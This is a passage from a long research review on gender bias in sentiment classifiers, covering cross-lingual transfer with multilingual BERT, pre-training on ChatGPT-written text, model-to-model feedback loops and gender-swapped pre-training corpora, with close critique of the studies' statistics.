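The charts in both studies have a shaded band around zero that marks 3% of the scale. The five labels span 4 steps, so the band extends 0.12 steps from zero, or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 3% limit comes from the 2018 competition, where the average differences stayed within that range.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the band arbitrary, since the amount of bias that matters depends on the application, and a value inside the band may still be unacceptable. The band is also wide compared with the 2018 results, because those averages left out the pairs that favoured the other gender, which put them further from zero than a mean polarity difference would be.

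### Separating pre-training from labels

Labelled reviews are scarce in most languages. A developer who wants a Japanese classifier can take a model pre-trained on many languages, fine-tune it on English reviews and use it on Japanese text. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, because the training uses no labelled Japanese examples. The classifier could pick up bias from the multilingual pre-training or from the English reviews.

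To find out which, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*) also fine-tuned multilingual BERT on reviews in the target language, a combination that developers rarely use. The comparisons are as follows, with Japanese as the example.

| From | To | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT, Japanese reviews | Multilingual BERT, Japanese reviews | The pre-trained model |
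| Multilingual BERT, Japanese reviews | Multilingual BERT, English reviews | The labelled reviews |
| Japanese BERT, Japanese reviews | Multilingual BERT, English reviews | Both |

Japanese BERT and multilingual BERT learned from the same reviews, so the labels can't explain a change in the gender difference when one model replaces the other. If the difference changes when English reviews replace Japanese ones, the pre-trained model can't be the reason. The last comparison gives the total effect of the shortcut.

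The classifier fine-tuned in English had about 2.2 million labelled reviews, compared with 200,000 in each target language. The English test gives some idea of how much this matters, because there the second comparison changes only the set of reviews, not their language. In English, the switch to multilingual BERT changed the gender difference more than the extra reviews did.

### Results by language

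This table compares the one-language classifiers with the ones that used multilingual BERT and English reviews.

| Language | Adjectives or articles agree in gender | Gender difference after the switch | Larger source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | Larger | Multilingual pre-training |
| Japanese | No | Larger | Multilingual pre-training |
| Chinese | No | Larger | English reviews |
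| German | Yes | Slightly smaller | Multilingual pre-training |
| Spanish | Yes | Slightly smaller | Multilingual pre-training |

"Larger" here means further from zero, whether the difference favours women or men. Japanese BERT had almost no gender difference, while both multilingual versions gave women clearly higher scores. For race, no classifier favoured the minority group on average, and the differences were generally bigger than for gender.

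Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted the directions in the table from grammar. German and Spanish mark a noun's gender on articles and many adjectives, so gender information appears throughout a text. Earlier research had found that this strengthens the gender information in a model's internal representations of words. Because a multilingual model uses the same network for all its languages, the researchers expected English, Chinese and Japanese to gain gender information from languages that mark gender this way, and German and Spanish to lose some.

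The paper reports that the prediction held in all five languages. If both directions were equally likely in each language, this would happen by chance one time in 32. But the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the paper also describes gender bias in German and Spanish as unchanged, with a slightly lower average and a much wider margin of error. For Chinese, it says in one place that bias increased and in another that the average was similar in size but had the opposite sign. Only English and Japanese are clear cases, and two languages are too few to show that grammar is the cause.

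Grammar can also affect the test, because a Spanish pair may differ in the emotion word as well as in the pronoun. If "enfadado" and "enfadada" appear in different kinds of reviews, a classifier could score them differently for reasons that have little to do with its treatment of men and women. A researcher could check this by comparing Spanish templates in which the emotion word changes with gender to those in which it stays the same.

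### Similar averages, different behaviour

In the researchers' tables of paired labels for Chinese, Chinese BERT mostly changed its label by a single step after a gender swap, and multilingual BERT with Chinese reviews behaved much the same. With English reviews, multilingual BERT often jumped between the extremes. This problem is not visible in the averages, which were about equally far from zero for this model and Chinese BERT.

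Such jumps can largely cancel out in the mean. Suppose that changing the gender from male to female lowers a classifier's label from 5 to 1 in ten of 100 pairs and raises it from 1 to 5 in seven. The mean difference is (10 − 7) × 4 / 100 = 0.12 steps, the same as for a classifier that lowers the label by one step in 12 pairs. But the mean absolute difference is 0.68 steps for the first classifier and 0.12 for the second.

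The Japanese tables show two ways of favouring women. With Japanese reviews, multilingual BERT mainly moved sentences between neutral and positive or negative, and didn't flip positive sentences to negative. With English reviews, the overall bias was smaller, but the classifier labelled sentences about women "very positive" too often.

Poor understanding of the target language could explain some of the extreme jumps, since it may make a classifier's output change unpredictably when any word is changed. The paper's F1 of 0.69 for the classifier with English labels was measured on English reviews, so it's unclear how well the classifier handled Chinese or Japanese.

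### Smaller copies of the models

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so that it needs less computation to run. Distilled versions of the one-language classifiers tended to have smaller gender differences, but distilled versions of the multilingual ones had significantly larger gender differences in German, Spanish and Chinese. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend that developers consider distilled models, which had less bias in most of their tests and lost only about 0.01 in F1. For multilingual classifiers, the evidence supporting this recommendation comes mainly from the tests for racial bias, where distillation reduced the differences.

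### Other explanations for the multilingual effect

Besides being trained on more languages, multilingual BERT is larger than the one-language models, with 179 million parameters instead of about 110 million. This difference in size matters less than it seems, because 68 million of the extra 69 million parameters come from its larger vocabulary, which has about 89,000 more entries at 768 parameters each.

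The learning rate is a bigger concern. It controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the researchers set it 100 times higher for the multilingual models. The pre-training texts came from Wikipedia, web crawls and similar sources, so the kind of text may also have changed with the languages.

The margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because they cover variation between sentence pairs but not between training runs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues noticed that bias varied a lot between runs and combined five runs to reduce this variation, but this still left only one combined classifier per condition.

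The sentences are translations of English templates, and each translator came from a single country. The translations may leave out ways of talking about men and women that have no English equivalent. They are also very different from the product reviews used to train the classifiers.

### Better-matched experiments

In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) avoided some of these problems by pre-training their own models. They trained one BERT model per language and two multilingual ones, using equal numbers of Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew. They trained one multilingual model on all the articles and the other on a sample no larger than a single language's share. They then fine-tuned the models for sentiment on labels in one language at a time.

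They measured how much the scores varied across races, religions and nationalities when the rest of the sentence stayed the same. They did this in five languages, separately for sentences about men and about women, which gave 30 comparisons. Multilingual pre-training increased the variation in 14, reduced it in 15 and left it unchanged in one. In a separate test, they fine-tuned multilingual BERT on labels in all five languages instead of one, and the variation increased in 26 of 30 comparisons.

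This is nearly the reverse of the other study's conclusion that pre-training was usually the larger source. The two results may be compatible, because the 30 comparisons are not about gender. The labelled texts were also of different kinds, including Amazon reviews, Italian tweets and Hebrew comments on politicians' Facebook pages. When Levy and colleagues used only Amazon reviews in three languages, multilingual fine-tuning changed the scores less, so part of its effect came from mixing kinds of text.

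The test of gender alone found no significant difference, but it had only 27 pairs per language. If the differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, their mean would have to reach about 0.02 to be significant. In larger sets of sentences that also mentioned a race, religion or nationality, scores for men and women differed significantly in many languages.

Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, found that multilingual pre-training reduced bias in every language on translated versions of two stereotype tests, though neither test measures sentiment. They compared one multilingual model with five single-language models, training each with about 2.6 billion parameters and 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

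However, the multilingual model was trained on only a fifth as much text in each language as the one-language models. On a reading test with four possible answers per question, it got 27% to 30% right, compared with 32% to 35% for the one-language models and 25% for guessing. A model that understands a sentence less well may be less likely to pick up the stereotype in it.

### Work since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on sentiment with newer models. The closest later test is the Bengali one by Das and colleagues, in which the multilingual model and the Bengali model favoured men about equally often.

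Most other recent work tests stereotypes. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 multilingual models in English and 29 other European languages. The strongest stereotypes, such as that women are empathetic and men are leaders, were the same everywhere. The models may have carried these stereotypes from one language to another, or they may have learned them separately from the texts in each language, since European cultures share many stereotypes.

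*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) gives more reason to suspect transfer between languages. When Anthropic's model Claude answered prompts in Korean, it linked gender with emotionality several times more strongly than Koreans do when they describe themselves. The paper names mostly English training text as a possible cause, but also suggests that later fairness training may work less well outside English. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds no single pattern across languages.

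Stereotype tests may also be a poor guide to sentiment scores. Goldfarb-Tarrant reports in *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024) that the most common fairness measure for pre-trained models doesn't predict how fair they are in a later task. A developer who needs to know a classifier's mean polarity difference in a particular language therefore has to measure it in that language.

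Some languages require a new kind of test. Finnish uses the same pronoun, "hän", for "he" and "she", so swapping pronouns leaves the sentence unchanged. According to *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), such pairs make it impossible to compare how a model treats each gender. A Finnish test has to use first names or words such as "mother" and "father" instead.

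## Does pre-training on AI-written text change the difference?

There is too little evidence to say whether pre-training on AI-written text changes the difference. In 2023, Anand pre-trained one model on news articles and another on ChatGPT's versions of the same stories, and sentiment classifiers built on the two had almost the same mean polarity difference. But the experiment could easily have missed a change of a third. Later studies used other measures, and most found that training on model-written text widens a gender gap of some kind.

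Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the web, where language models now write a growing share of the pages. If models learn a bias and reproduce it in their writing, later models trained on that text could learn it too.

### Two corpora from the same stories

Anand started with about 25,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a short human-written summary. In April 2023, Anand sent every summary to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked for a news article of the same length as the original. Anand deliberately kept the prompt simple, gave no instructions about tone, and left the sampling settings at their defaults. Generating the articles cost about $31.

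In one summary, for example, masked gunmen beat the Egyptian presidential candidate Aboul Fotouh and his driver. ChatGPT's article has the same story and adds details, such as a planned meeting with Bedouin leaders.

The two collections are about equally long, but they differ in style.

| | News articles | ChatGPT articles |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 8,966,581 | 8,798,474 |
| Distinct words | 159,105 | 90,145 |
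| Named entities per article | 41 | 22 |
| Words per sentence | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 55.5 | 46.5 |

ChatGPT's articles have only about half as many named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like) as the news articles, so they are less specific. Anand also scored both collections with VADER, a word-list sentiment tool, and found more positive language in the ChatGPT articles, more neutral language in the news and about the same amount of negative language in both. Anand suspects that the positive tone comes from the human feedback OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

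Pre-training on more positive text need not change the mean polarity difference. If sentences about men and sentences about women become more positive by the same amount, the change shouldn't shift a model's scores in favor of either gender. The tone would matter if ChatGPT increased the positivity of stories about one gender more than stories about the other, which Anand didn't check.

Anand then pre-trained one RoBERTa model on each collection with identical settings, going through the text 75 times. Anand never states that training began from random values, but several details imply it. Each model learned from only one collection. Both work only with lowercase text, unlike the original RoBERTa, which Anand fine-tuned separately as a benchmark. The new models also scored about 64 and 65 out of 100 on a question-answering test on which the original scored 84, a gap that would be surprising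 if they had started from the original's parameters.

### Nearly equal averages

For the sentiment test, Anand pooled all 50,000 IMDb reviews and randomly split them in half five times. Each half served once for fine-tuning and once for testing, which gave ten classifiers per pre-trained model. The table shows their mean polarity differences, where "1a" and "1b" refer to the two halves of the first split.

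| Split | News | ChatGPT | News minus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.0060 | 0.0042 | +0.0018 |
| 1b | 0.0052 | 0.0059 | −0.0007 |
| 2a | 0.0065 | 0.0047 | +0.0018 |
| 2b | 0.0048 | 0.0024 | +0.0024 |
| 3a | 0.0044 | 0.0048 | −0.0004 |
| 3b | 0.0056 | 0.0059 | −0.0003 |
| 4a | 0.0074 | 0.0067 | +0.0007 |
| 4b | 0.0041 | 0.0025 | +0.0016 |
| 5a | 0.0085 | 0.0109 | −0.0024 |
| 5b | 0.0040 | 0.0045 | −0.0005 |

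The averages are 0.0056 for the news model and 0.0053 for the ChatGPT model. All 20 values favour the male versions, but they aren't independent, because they come from only two pre-trained models and one set of reviews. The swapping errors described earlier could also have shifted all 20 values in one direction, but they are less likely to have affected the gap between the two models.

The mean absolute difference was slightly lower for the ChatGPT model in eight of the ten splits. It averaged 0.0114, compared with 0.0117 for the news model. In both models, the pro-male part was almost three times as large as the pro-female part, so the pre-training text hardly changed the balance either.

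These differences are larger than those Jentzsch and Turan measured for the original RoBERTa base, which were at most 0.0020 with untouched reviews. We can't tell whether the small pre-training corpora caused this, because Anand reports only the original model's accuracy, not its gender difference. Low accuracy can't explain the larger differences, since Anand's classifiers reached about 85%, slightly more than the best of Jentzsch and Turan's.

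In the table, the two models' values tend to rise and fall together from split to split, with a correlation of about 0.8 (0.6 without split 5a, where both are highest). The models had different pre-training text, so something about the split must have moved them both. It could be the reviews used for fine-tuning, the reviews used for testing, or the random starting values, if Anand used the same ones for both models. The standard deviation across the ten splits was 0.0015 for the news model and 0.0024 for the ChatGPT model, both larger than the difference between their averages, which was 0.0004 before rounding.

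### What the significance test could detect

Anand compared the two models with a 5x2 cross-validation t-test, a 1998 method for comparing two ways of training a classifier. Every split reuses the same 50,000 reviews, so an ordinary t-test on the ten differences would make the result look more certain than it is.

The 5x2 test uses the ten differences only to estimate how much the result varies. For each split, it takes the two differences, a and b, and computes a variance:

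s² = (a − b)² / 2

It then divides the very first difference by the square root of the average variance:

t = a₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5)

In the first split, a is 0.0018 and b is −0.0007, so s² is 0.0025² / 2 ≈ 0.0000031. The average s² over all five splits is about 0.0000011, and its square root is 0.00105. This gives t = 0.0018 / 0.00105 ≈ 1.71, close to Anand's 1.712. The p-value is 0.147, and Anand concludes that the two models do not differ significantly in gender bias.

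But the test has only five degrees of freedom, so t has to exceed 2.57 instead of the usual 2 for the result to be significant. The first difference would have had to be larger than 2.57 × 0.00105 ≈ 0.0027, about half of the bias that Anand measured. If ChatGPT's text really did halve the mean polarity difference, the test would miss it nearly half the time, and it would usually miss a cut of a third.

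The result also depends on which difference comes first. Here, t would be 2.3 with split 2b in the numerator and −2.3 with split 5a. None of the ten differences would have given a significant result, but in Anand's question-answering test the order did decide the outcome. The ChatGPT model did better in all ten comparisons, yet the test gave t = −2.035 and p = 0.097. If the second half of the second split had come first, t would have been about −3.3 and the difference would have counted as significant.

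The test can detect a small difference between two models if the difference is steady across splits. The ChatGPT model classified 85.8% of the film reviews correctly and the news model 85.1%. This small gap was nearly the same in every split, so t was −11.1. The gender difference varied far more relative to its size.

Averaging all ten differences makes better use of the data and gives 0.0004. If the ten were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.0007 to +0.0015, which ranges from a slightly larger bias after pre-training on ChatGPT's text to a reduction of about a quarter. The true interval must be wider because the splits overlap.

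It must be wider for a second reason. Anand pre-trained each model once, with one random seed, so all ten classifiers in a column share that run's chance effects. The 25 BERT runs described earlier differed widely in occupational bias, and if sentiment bias varies even a fraction as much, two models can't show what ChatGPT's text does in general. "No significant difference" here means that the experiment was too small to find any but a very large difference.

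### What the corpora contained about gender

Because ChatGPT worked from summaries of real articles, both collections are about the same people and events. If a summary is about a male politician whom gunmen attacked, so are both articles. Any effect therefore has to come from how ChatGPT writes. But sharing the same subjects may also have kept the links between gender and good or bad news almost the same in both collections. AI-written text on the web also differs from journalism in its choice of subjects, and Anand's design doesn't test the effect of that difference.

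Anand counted words, names and sentences but not gendered words, and didn't compare the tone of passages about men with the tone of passages about women. It is therefore unclear whether the two collections differed in how men and women were portrayed, which mattered most for the question. Both collections were also tiny, since the original RoBERTa was trained on roughly 3,000 times as much text. A model with so little pre-training may learn most of its associations with "he" and "she" from the film reviews, which were the same for both models.

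Other research suggests that AI-written text can mention women much more or much less often than human text, depending on the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that news articles by Grover and GPT-2, two models from 2019, contained a much smaller share of female words than the articles they were based on. When Li and colleagues asked the newer Llama 3.1 8B for professional biographies without specifying a gender, it wrote more about women than about men in most of the six professions they tried, including software engineer and professor.

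One reason could be post-training, the stages after pre-training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Gadhia and Hoyle (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had successive versions of OLMo 3, a fully open language model, write stories about invented people with a given occupation and education. Every stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. When the prompt stated the gender, post-training made the stories about men more varied. The stories about women gained less variety, and after the later stages that gain was no longer significant.

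A corpus from a 2026 model might thus mention women more often than Anand's did and describe them more uniformly. How often a text mentions women doesn't determine whether it describes them favorably, so neither finding predicts the sign of a sentiment classifier's mean polarity difference.

### Does the bias grow when models learn from models?

Nobody seems to have repeated Anand's experiment with a sentiment classifier. Researchers have instead studied feedback loops, in which a model writes text, the same model or a new one trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

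Such a loop doesn't have to strengthen a bias. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a training corpus are women. A model that writes 80% of its nurses as women passes the association on unchanged. If it always picks the more likely gender, all its nurses will be women, and the next model will learn a stronger association. *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) supports this reasoning. It tracked statistics such as the gender bias of a model's predictions and found that amplification depends closely on whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) reached a more pessimistic general result, that training on earlier models' outputs can reduce fairness and the representation of minorities.

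Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the most direct recent test on gender, reported in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. Then they had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated this for five rounds.

Their main measure was the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised the right profession when it had to choose between two related ones, such as nurse and physician. They squared the gaps for the 28 professions, averaged the squares and took the square root. The table gives the results in percentage points. All four settings start at 13.2, the value after training on the human biographies.

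| How the model wrote the biographies | Starting point of each round | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued the opening of a real one | Previous round's model | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Followed three real examples | Previous round's model | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued the opening of a real one | Earlier model | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Followed three real examples | Earlier model | 19.7 | 18.9 |

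When Proskurina and colleagues trained repeatedly on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2, so the model-written text, and not just the extra training, widened it. The exception in the second row is probably not a sign of fairness. By the fifth round, that model's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test.

In the first setting, the male-minus-female gap for nurses went from −9 to −43 points, so the model ended up recognising female nurses far more reliably than male ones. For professors, the gap went from +22 to +31. These changes fit the idea that the loop exaggerates existing associations, but other professions moved erratically. The gap for physicians started at 15 and was 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12 after the five successive rounds. Proskurina and colleagues also appear to have run each setting only once.

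Their other measures don't all agree. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, the bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the first setting. On the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, the model's preference for stereotypes fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, slightly closer to neutral. Researchers who had used only CrowS-Pairs in that setting might have concluded that the loop was harmless.

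Professions are also especially likely to show amplification, because their strong link with gender gives the model a clear pattern to exaggerate. The link between gender and sentiment is weaker, so this kind of loop might have little effect on the mean polarity difference, or might shift it in a random direction.

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found that repeated generation can reduce a bias. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", had it write five new instructions from each, and repeated this for three generations without retraining the model. One measure of bias was the share of instructions that an embedding model, which turns text into numbers, placed clearly closer to typically male or typically female topics. It rose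 from 0.080 to 0.109 in the set that started with the least bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in the set that started with the most.

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the text drifts towards the model's own level of bias, which they put at 0.11 to 0.13. The most biased set was still well above that after three generations, so the convergence is partly a guess. Their second measure followed a different pattern. The share of gendered instructions that paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the least biased set and barely changed in the most biased one.

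Li and colleagues studied fine-tuning instead of pre-training, and tested salary advice as well as the recognition of professions. In each round, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of half real biographies and half biographies it had written itself, without being told which gender to write about. Over several rounds, the salaries it recommended for men rose and those for women fell. This pay gap widened even though the model had written more biographies of women than of men in most professions.

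When Li and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the direction reversed. They replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with model-written ones, and prompted the model to include some form of bias in most of these. After fine-tuning, the model lowered its recommended salaries for men, raised them for women, and recommended fewer men for hiring. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make the model fair had left it inclined to favour women, and that training on its own text strengthened this tendency.

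## What happens when the gendered content of the pre-training corpus is changed?

Changing the gendered words in a pre-training corpus usually weakens the gender stereotypes a model learns. Researchers don't know whether it also changes the mean polarity difference, because they have mostly tested the edited models on pronouns, occupations and stereotypes. The closest test on sentiment labels seems to have used only about 200 sentences, and its results went in both directions.

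### Why edit the text instead of comparing models?

Comparing finished models such as BERT and RoBERTa can't isolate the effect of their pre-training text, because the models also differ in other ways. If a researcher instead trains the same model twice and changes only the gendered words in the text, any difference in the results must come from those words or from chance.

Training a large model twice from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Some developers publish many checkpoints along with the training text in its exact order. A researcher loads a checkpoint, edits the next stretch of text and continues training with the original settings. The researcher then compares the result with a model trained on the same stretch unedited.

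This method tests only the part of pre-training that uses edited text. The model has already learned from all the earlier text, so a small effect may just mean that the edited part was too short or came too late.

### Swapping pronouns partway through training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used this method on four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. They went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

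The models were tested on sentences from WinoBias, which mention two occupations and a pronoun. In one example, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model must choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical answers, so 50% means no bias. The edit lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from giving mostly stereotypical answers to giving mostly anti-stereotypical ones. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, most clearly in the larger models, and general language ability barely declined.

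Part of this improvement may come from a general preference for feminine pronouns. A model that always answered "her" would give the stereotypical answer for librarians but not for movers. It would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both, even if it still associated movers with men more strongly than it did librarians.

Biderman and colleagues did not measure sentiment, and their edit could shift a sentiment classifier in either direction. The edit replaces "he" with "she" throughout the text, in reports of crimes as well as prizes. If the original text was harsher about men, "she" would take on some of those negative associations and the mean polarity difference would rise, whereas it would fall if the text was kinder about men.

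Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more targeted edit to the training text of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences, they selected those in which the model linked the pronoun to the right person only when it matched the stereotype. They then searched the next stretch of training text for documents that mention the occupations in these pairs. For occupations with mostly male workers, they made the pronouns in these documents feminine, and in a separate experiment they did the reverse for occupations with mostly female workers.

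The edited stretches of pre-training were early and short, lasting 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. The swap narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences in both models and for both groups of occupations. The smaller model started with the larger gap and improved more.

The researchers had selected only sentences that showed a bias, so the gap could have shrunk by chance in any new training run. To account for this, they compared the edited runs with reruns on the original text, and repeated each run three times. The reruns gave different results even though they started from the same point and used the same text in the same order. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to the way training is spread across many processors. The text is therefore not quite the only difference between the edited runs and the reruns.

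They measured only pronoun resolution and did not check whether the effect lasts through the rest of pre-training. A link between "mechanic" and "he" is also weak evidence of whether a model links "he" with praise or blame. But the method would suit sentiment well. A researcher could search for emotion words instead of occupations, swap the pronouns in the matching documents, and fine-tune both versions of the model as sentiment classifiers.

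### Pre-training from scratch on swapped text

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea of balanced data to pre-training in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. They trained BERT large and ALBERT large from scratch on text from the English Wikipedia. For every sentence with a gendered word from their list, the training text also included a copy with that word swapped. They then fine-tuned the models for three tasks.

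One task is fairly close to a sentiment test because it scores each member of a pair. The model rates how similar "A man is walking" is to "A nurse is walking", then rates "A woman is walking" against the same sentence. The two ratings should be equal. The researchers repeated this with 276 sentences and many occupations, and correlated the differences in rating with the share of women in each occupation. They computed a similar correlation for pronoun resolution. For the third task, recognising occupations from biographies, they measured how steeply the gap in accuracy between women and men rises with the share of women in the occupation.

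| Measure (0 = no link with the share of women) | BERT large, public model | BERT large, swapped text | ALBERT large, public model | ALBERT large, swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Pronoun resolution (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point on any task. The improvement in sentence similarity persisted after fine-tuning. BERT relearned some gender associations from the labelled examples, but fewer than the public model did.

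These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of swapping, because the baselines are the public models rather than new ones trained on unswapped Wikipedia text. Each condition also seems to have only one pre-training run. BERT's drop from 0.37 to 0.25 in pronoun resolution could easily be chance, since a very similar correlation varied far more than that across Sellam and colleagues' 25 runs of BERT base.

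The biography result agrees with what Steed and colleagues found on the same kind of task. Sentiment labels are less strongly linked to gender than occupations are, so the effects of editing the pre-training text may be more likely to persist in a sentiment classifier.

Even so, we can't infer from the similarity result what would happen to a mean difference. Suppose a model rated the sentence about a man 0.01 higher for every occupation. The correlation with the share of women would be zero, but the mean difference would be 0.01.

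Webster and colleagues also trained the public models further on the swapped sentences alone. This changed the measures more but sometimes overshot, reversing the link between gender and occupation. Biderman and colleagues' largest model may have overshot in the same way, since its edited text also lacked the original pronouns.

Swapping words such as "man" and "woman" did little to reduce the gender bias associated with first names. The researchers had BERT fill in blanks in sentences about named people and counted the words it used significantly more for one gender. The average per sentence template fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. In a follow-up, they continued training a public BERT model on text in which they had also replaced names beginning with A to M, picking the new name's gender at random. The count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names, and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N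 to Z, which they hadn't replaced. A sentiment test that uses names could therefore still show bias after an edit that removed it for pronouns.

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* replaced the word list with a rewriter, a language model trained on nearly 100,000 examples of human rewriting. The rewriter changes the gender, race or age of one person in a passage and adjusts the other mentions to match. The researchers ran it over RoBERTa's pre-training text and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and FairBERTa to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and counted how many labels changed when the rewriter altered the test sentences.

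| Amount of pre-training text | RoBERTa | FairBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes | 1.02% | 2.04% |
| 160 gigabytes | 2.55% | 1.02% |

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing how edited pre-training text affects sentiment scores, but the evidence is weak. All four figures are multiples of 0.51%, which fits a test set of 196 sentences. If so, the labels changed for two sentences versus four in the first row, and for five versus two in the second. The model trained on edited text did worse in the first row, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers trained both of its models themselves, whereas the larger RoBERTa is the public one.

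Averaged over five language tasks, FairBERTa changed fewer labels than RoBERTa, at 4.25% against 4.75% with the smaller corpus and 3.57% against 4.66% with the larger one. These figures are flip rates, so they don't show which gender scored higher, and they cover changes of race and age as well as gender.

### Can small models stand in for BERT?

Pre-training a BERT model takes more than 500 hours on a single graphics processor, which helps explain why so few of these experiments exist. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, looked for a faster substitute in BabyLMs, which take only about 30 hours each. BabyLMs are language models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, from sources including speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles.

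The BabyLM corpus over-represents men, as BERT's training text does. Male words make up 2.07% of the BabyLM corpus and female words 1.03%, a ratio of two to one. In a reconstruction of BERT's corpus, the shares are 1.83% and 1.30%, a ratio of 1.4 to one.

Trhlik and colleagues applied six existing methods for reducing bias to both the small model and BERT to test whether the two respond similarly. The resulting changes in stereotype scores and language ability had a canonical correlation of 0.981 between the models. Canonical correlation weights the two kinds of change to maximize the agreement between the models, so with only six methods it probably overstates the match. Another BabyLM, trained with many more passes through its text, had a lower correlation with BERT, 0.796.

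They then pre-trained the low-compute model on a corpus that included a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word. This made the corpus 59% larger, so they also trained a control model on the original text plus the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both models lost the same amount of language ability, but the swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. Repeating the swap with four random seeds gave similar results. Jentzsch and Turan's experiment with balanced fine-tuning data lacked such a control.

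Content other than gendered words also affected bias. Deleting toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, lowered bias much more than deleting the same number of harmless ones.

"Bias" here is the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, so these results concern stereotypes, not sentiment. But at 30 hours per model, repeating the experiment with a sentiment measure and multiple runs would be feasible.

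### Does the tone of the text matter more than the counts?

A corpus could mention men and women equally often and still describe one group more harshly. This difference in tone seems more likely to affect a sentiment classifier than the number of mentions. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the tone of pre-training text with the behaviour of the resulting models, though mainly for groups such as Muslims, gay people and the elderly.

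Researchers pre-trained BERT models in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on web pages, Wikipedia or both. They used a sentiment classifier to score the sentences in each corpus that mention any of about 50 groups. The web text was more negative than Wikipedia about almost all of them. They then had the models complete sentences about each group and scored the completions with the same classifier. The models trained on web pages produced the most negative completions, with words such as "stupid" and "insane", and those trained on Wikipedia produced the least negative. The models trained on both were in between.

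The sentiment classifier may itself react to a word like "Muslim", but that should affect both corpora about equally. The larger problem is that this compares two separate corpora instead of editing one, and web pages and Wikipedia differ in far more than their tone about these groups.

The difference also mattered less after fine-tuning. When Ali and colleagues fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments, larger models raised fewer false alarms regardless of their pre-training text, but sentences with words such as "gay" and "queer" still caused unusually many. However, the fine-tuning data consisted of generated sentences about the same 50 groups, so the classifiers had many labelled examples of each. Ordinary film reviews contain much less direct evidence about whether "he" or "she" should affect the score, so a classifier fine-tuned on them might keep more of the tone it learned in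 pre-training.

The models' preference for "he" or "she" across 28 occupations grew slightly with model size after training on Wikipedia but shrank after training on web pages. Wikipedia also paired "professor" with masculine pronouns more often than the web text did. Wikipedia thus had some of the stronger occupational stereotypes despite its more positive tone, which is a good reason not to substitute a stereotype test for a sentiment test.

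### Word counts and later training

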